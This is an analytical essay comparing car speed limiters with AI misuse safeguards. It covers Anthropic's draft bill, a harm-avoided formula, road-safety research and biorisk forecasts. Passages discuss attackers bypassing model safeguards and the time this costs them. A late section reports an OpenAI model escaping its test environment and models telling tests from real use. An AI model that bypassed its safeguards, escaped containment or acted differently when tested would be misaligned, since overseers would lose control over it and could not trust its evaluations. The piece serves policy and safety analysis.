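Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators under Anthropic's draft could certify themselves, while the FRONTIER Act would require licences. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects that these evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. In its June framework, Anthropic had itself warned against "evaluator shopping" and suggested government ratings, licences and the random assignment of evaluators to developers, but the draft required none of these.

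The power to block a model caused the sharpest disagreement. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the court would have to consider how a block might harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that because some AI disasters would be irreversible, the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue in court afterwards.

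Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He also accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". The fear of abuse is reasonable, even if it also suits Anthropic's business, because the government shut Fable 5 down for 19 days without giving specific reasons. One option in the June framework would partly address both concerns by letting the agency block a model immediately in an emergency, with the block ending after a set period unless a court upheld it.

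Cimino defended the thresholds for deaths and damage by saying they came directly from California law, though he agreed it was probably time to review them. But California uses the figure of 50 people to define which risks a developer has to plan for. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to convince a judge that harm on that scale was imminent before it could act, which is much harder to do.

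Anthropic's draft was closer to the FRONTIER Act on state laws than some of its angry critics suggested. Hashim reports that both would override the California and New York laws on frontier AI and leave child-safety laws alone. The draft went further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could have tightened the rules later. But Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

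Cimino said Anthropic would rewrite the section on state laws and that the draft had never contained everything the company wanted. In December, Amodei acknowledged mistakes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that his staff had gone beyond their task, and that he had not read it. This may explain why the draft was weaker than the framework, but congressional staff had already received it as an example of what Anthropic would accept.

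Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing a different bill, which her sources considered the only viable option before 2027.

Negotiators kept the requirements in both the EU's speed rule and California's SB 53 but weakened the parts that would have constrained companies most. Carmakers got the option of a beep that drivers can ignore, and SB 53's opponents got the audits removed and the maximum penalty cut by 90%. The EU still specified what a speed warning must do and how accurate it must be, so inspectors can test a new car against the rule, but SB 53 sets no such standard for AI safeguards. California can therefore check only whether a company has done what it promised.

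## When a cap reduces harm: a calculation for roads and for AI

The number of people who obey a cap is a poor guide to how much harm it prevents, because the few who get around it may cause most of the harm. A short calculation that accounts for this works for both cars and AI models.

### Building the formula

Suppose speeding causes 100 serious injuries a year in a town, and a speed cap would prevent 60 of them if it limited every car all the time. The cap is then 60% effective.

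Drivers sometimes override the cap, and it prevents no injuries while they do. If 80% of the driving that would cause injuries stays capped, the cap prevents 48 injuries instead of 60. Some drivers may also switch to older cars that have no cap. If a tenth of the dangerous driving moves to those cars, the benefit falls by a tenth, to about 43 injuries.

Some groups of users cause more harm than others, and some get round the cap more often, so each group needs its own calculation:

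harm avoided = the group's share of all harm × the cap's effectiveness × the share of its harmful use that stays capped × the share that has not moved to another product

The overall benefit is the total across the groups minus any new harm the cap causes, or A = Σ(h × e × k × s) − N. Here h, e, k and s are the four terms above, in order, and N is the new harm.

*Results of Simulator Experiments* (Jamson, Chorlton and colleagues, 2007) found riskier overtaking with mandatory ISA, which could cause new crashes. If these crashes injured three people a year in the imaginary town, the net benefit would fall from 43 fewer injuries a year to 40.

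The formula treats each vehicle separately. A capped car can also slow the cars behind it, but this matters little. *Speed Limit Adherence and its Effect on Road Safety and Climate Change* (Carsten, Lai and colleagues, 2008) reports traffic simulations in which doubling the share of vehicles with ISA roughly doubled its effect, and there was no point at which enough cars were capped to slow all the others.

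### A road example

The inputs in this table are invented. They describe a cap that is 60% effective, with no substitution and no new harm.

| | Ordinary drivers | Risky drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all drivers | 90% | 10% |
| Share of all harm | 50% | 50% |
| Share of harmful driving with the cap overridden | 5% | 40% |
| Harm avoided, as a share of the total | 28.5% | 18% |

The cap avoids 46.5% of all harm. The risky drivers cause half the harm, so their override rate should get half the weight. Weighted this way, the overall override rate is 22.5%. The average driver overrides the cap only 8.5% of the time, and using that rate instead would overstate the harm avoided as 54.9%.

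If the risky drivers overrode the cap 80% of the time instead of 40%, the average override rate would rise by four percentage points, to 12.5%, but the harm avoided would fall by 12 points, to 34.5%.

The gap between average and harm-weighted overriding may be even larger on real roads. Carsten and colleagues used speeds from the British trial to estimate that, if every suitable vehicle had ISA, a voluntary system would prevent 12.0% of injury crashes and a mandatory one 28.9%. Overriding therefore removed about 58% of the benefit, although the trial's drivers overrode the limiter for only about 9% of their distance. People override a limiter when they want to go fast, which is when it would help most.

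That 58% is probably too high. The researchers had no drivers with mandatory ISA, so they instead used the parts of the trial when drivers had left the voluntary limiter engaged. Those parts probably included more slow traffic, where nobody could have sped anyway. Even if the true figure were half that, overriding would still matter about three times as much as the share of distance suggests.

### From lower speeds to fewer deaths

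Researchers can estimate a speed cap's effectiveness from how much it slows traffic. The best-known method is the power model of the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson, which grew out of changes to rural speed limits in Sweden between 1967 and 1972. It multiplies the old number of crashes by the ratio of the new average speed to the old one, raised to a power:

crashes after = crashes before × (speed after ÷ speed before)ⁿ

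The power n is 4 for fatal crashes, 3 for crashes that kill or seriously injure someone, and 2 for all crashes with injuries. If the average speed falls by 5%, the ratio is 0.95. Since 0.95⁴ is about 0.81, fatal crashes should fall by about 19%. The same change should prevent 14% of fatal and serious crashes and 10% of all injury crashes. The power is higher for worse crashes because speed makes a crash both more likely and more severe.

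*Nilsson's Power Model connecting speed and road trauma* points out that Sweden's rural roads were a poor guide to city streets. Elvik's *The Power Model of the relationship between speed and road safety* (2009) therefore used 526 estimates from 115 studies to produce separate versions of the model for urban and rural roads. The French road-safety observatory, ONISR (2019), gives the revised exponents for fatal crashes as 4.1 outside towns and 2.6 on urban roads. A 5% cut in speed would then prevent 19% of fatal crashes outside towns but only about 12% on urban roads.

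In a later review, *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019) used only studies with data from after 2000 and found that the link between speed and harm had, if anything, become stronger as cars became safer. For injury crashes, the power was 3.9, nearly double an earlier estimate of 2.1. They suggest that a driver with modern brakes and stability control may just avoid a crash at 50 km/h but not at 55, whereas an older car would have crashed at both speeds.

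For the number of people killed, the new power was 5.5, so a 5% cut in speed would prevent about 25% of deaths. Nilsson's power of 4 applies to fatal crashes, and one crash can kill several people, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The estimate of 5.5 is also based on only 18 results.

An exponential model fits the data about as well as the power model. In it, the effect depends on how many km/h traffic slows by rather than the percentage, so a cut of 5 km/h prevents about 33% of deaths whatever the starting speed. In the power model with a power of 5.5, the same cut prevents 27% of deaths if traffic was doing 90 km/h and 44% if it was doing 50. The choice of model therefore affects whether a cap seems more useful in towns or on fast roads.

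Both models describe average traffic speeds, but a cap acts on individual drivers. Elvik and colleagues reanalysed three Australian studies of individual drivers and found a relationship of the same shape, though perhaps slightly weaker. They accept the criticism that these studies did not control for other differences between fast and slow drivers, such as age or experience.

If the original power of 4 holds for individuals, a driver who would go 75 mph on a rural road but has to stay at 60 is about 59% less likely to have a fatal crash. An effectiveness of 60% is therefore realistic for drivers who speed by that much, but too high for the many who go only slightly over the limit.

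### Whether drivers cancel out the benefit

People who feel safer may take more risks, which reduces the benefit of a safety measure. This is called risk compensation, or offsetting behaviour. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that for this reason the American safety rules of the 1960s, which required seat belts and other protection, had saved no lives overall. He thought the rules had made crashes less dangerous for people in cars, but had also led to more reckless driving, which caused more crashes and more deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

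If full offsetting also applied to speed caps, the new harm in the formula would equal the harm the cap prevented. But most later research on car safety does not support full offsetting. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) rejected Peltzman's assumptions, model and data. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but much less than the gain from the safety equipment. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) reran Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no offsetting.

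Seat-belt laws provide a useful test because American states introduced them at different times. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, compared states from 1983 to 2019. Where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, deaths among people in vehicles fell by 5–9%. If belts had made drivers reckless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen, but the main analysis found no such increase. Some alternative analyses did find one, including when the researchers weighted states by population, so a small effect remains possible.

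Some evidence also supports Peltzman. According to *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, most earlier tests had found some offsetting, although they used national or other aggregate figures instead of following individual drivers. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found complete offsetting among Formula One drivers, whose cars became safer from 1963 to 1973 while the number of driver casualties stayed about the same. However, racing drivers have an unusually strong reason to turn extra safety into speed, because their job is to go faster.

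Peltzman now calls his original study "a primitive piece of work". In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he says that his critics accept that offsetting happens and dispute only its size.

Speed caps should cause less offsetting than seat belts, because a belt makes fast driving less dangerous for the driver while a cap prevents it. Drivers can still take other risks, and those in the British trial did drive through amber lights more often. But they also reported fewer errors, lapses and violations as the trial went on, according to Lai and colleagues. Self-reports are not very reliable, but we would expect the opposite trend if offsetting were full. If new risks cancelled a fifth of the benefit in the road example, the cap would still prevent about 37% of the harm.

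### An AI example

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company hosts an AI model with a million users, and that 100 of them would cause almost all the severe harm by getting the model's help with weapons. The company adds a cap that prevents 95% of the harm from any use it covers. But these 100 people are determined, so only 20% of their harmful use stays capped.

The cap avoids 95% × 20%, or 19%, of the severe harm. The other 999,900 users never try to bypass it, but that doesn't change the result. If 80 of the 100 dangerous users succeed, the company could truthfully report that only 0.008% of its users had bypassed the cap, even though most of the harm would still happen.

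The result depends heavily on how much harmful use stays capped:

| Harmful use that stays capped | Severe harm avoided |
|---|---|
| 20% | 19% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 80% | 76% |

Improving the cap's effectiveness from 95% to 99% would help much less, raising the harm avoided from 19% to 19.8%. In this example, the company should work on making the cap harder to bypass rather than more effective on people already subject to it.

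The benefit shrinks further when users switch to other models. If half of the harmful use moves to an equally capable open-weight model, the harm avoided falls from 19% to 9.5%. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that safeguards vary greatly between developers, so dangerous users could also switch to another company's model.

### Estimating the AI numbers

Trial cars recorded when drivers overrode the limiter, but nobody has a comparable record of what would-be attackers do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating their behaviour from how long people would be willing to spend on an attack and how long it would take without the AI model, with an uncapped model and with a capped one.

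In a simplified example with invented numbers, an attack takes 40 weeks without AI, 10 weeks with an uncapped model, and 30 weeks with a capped model, because bypassing the cap adds 20 weeks. Ten people would be willing to spend 10 weeks on the attack, but only three of them would spend 30 and only two would spend 40. Two people would therefore try without AI, ten with an uncapped model, and three with a capped one. The cap prevents seven of the eight attempts that an uncapped model would add, although a patient attacker can still bypass it.

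A developer would estimate the 20 weeks by paying testers to attack the cap and adding time for the accounts the company would have banned. The developer would have to keep testing after release, because once someone publishes a bypass that works on any question, other attackers may need only minutes. Clymer and colleagues cover only novices with less than $30,000 to spend, not governments or well-funded groups, and they leave out open-weight models.

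Their comparison with having no model at all matters because a cap can lead a company to release a model it would otherwise hold back. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on this basis, once it judged its classifiers strong enough. In the example above, the capped model results in seven fewer attempts than an uncapped release, but one more than no release. This is the closest AI equivalent to Peltzman's argument, except that the developer takes the extra risk instead of the user.

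Experts have also estimated how well caps could protect against biological weapons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028.

| Situation | Median estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
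| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards would remove about 89% of the extra risk, compared with 19% in the invented example. They are also much broader than a cap on one model. Leading models would have to be closed and protected against jailbreaks, which would reduce substitution. Companies that make DNA to order would also have to screen customers and orders, so someone who bypassed the chatbot's cap would still need to get the DNA.

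These are opinions, and forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI. Most of the specialists thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help in a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was that 27% of those with AI would complete the three main tasks, compared with 12% of those with only the internet. The actual rates were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

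After seeing the trial's results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and current ones are much more capable. The forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

### Why AI is harder to cap than a car

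A car doing 45 mph in a 30 mph zone is over the limit whoever is driving, but there is no such limit for dangerous knowledge, because much of it is "dual-use", as useful to a vaccine researcher as to an attacker. Lowering a speed cap mostly makes journeys longer, while tightening a cap on biology can block valuable research. AI also has no equivalent of the power model, so nobody can calculate how much harm a company would prevent by making its model 5% worse at virology.

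Copying also puts AI caps at a disadvantage. A driver who removes a limiter uncaps only one car, and an inspector can find that car and order its repair. Someone who removes the cap from an open-weight model can share the altered files with thousands of people, and nobody can recall all the copies. One person can therefore sharply reduce the share of harmful use that stays capped. This weakens the case for capping open models and gives companies with closed models a strong reason to protect the weights from theft.

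Unlike an engine, an AI agent (a model that takes actions by itself) might also work against its cap. The unreleased OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment shows that this is a practical problem. If an agent can get round its cap, harm may occur even when every user obeys the rules. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that leading models can increasingly tell tests from real use, so a cap that prevents 95% of harm in tests might prevent less after release. Withholding tools and permissions is safer than relying on training the model to refuse, because it does not depend on the model's cooperation. But an agent that is good at hacking may be able to break into systems it has no permission to use.

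### Why AI is easier to cap in other ways

A company that hosts its own model can add or fix a cap for every user at once, whereas speed caps spread only as people replace their vehicles. Carsten and colleagues estimated that voluntary ISA would prevent 2.4% of injury crashes if a fifth of vehicles had it and 12.0% if all of them did.

The company can also watch for people trying to get round the cap. It can suspend an account after repeated suspicious requests, check the user's identity and report serious cases to the police. An ordinary car does none of this when its driver floors the accelerator.

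The case for a cap is also stronger when few people want what it blocks. Many drivers want to speed sometimes, so a strict speed cap frustrates much of the public. Hardly anyone wants help making a biological weapon, so a company can block such help completely without affecting most customers. The block mainly hinders scientists with legitimate questions, and trusted access can reduce that problem.

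Finally, an AI cap does not always have to stop an attacker by itself. A driver who overrides a speed cap can do harm within seconds, but someone who gets instructions for a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so the cap only has to make a difficult project harder. Cyberattackers face fewer other obstacles, because they can do most of the work on a computer and an AI agent may be able to do much of it alone.
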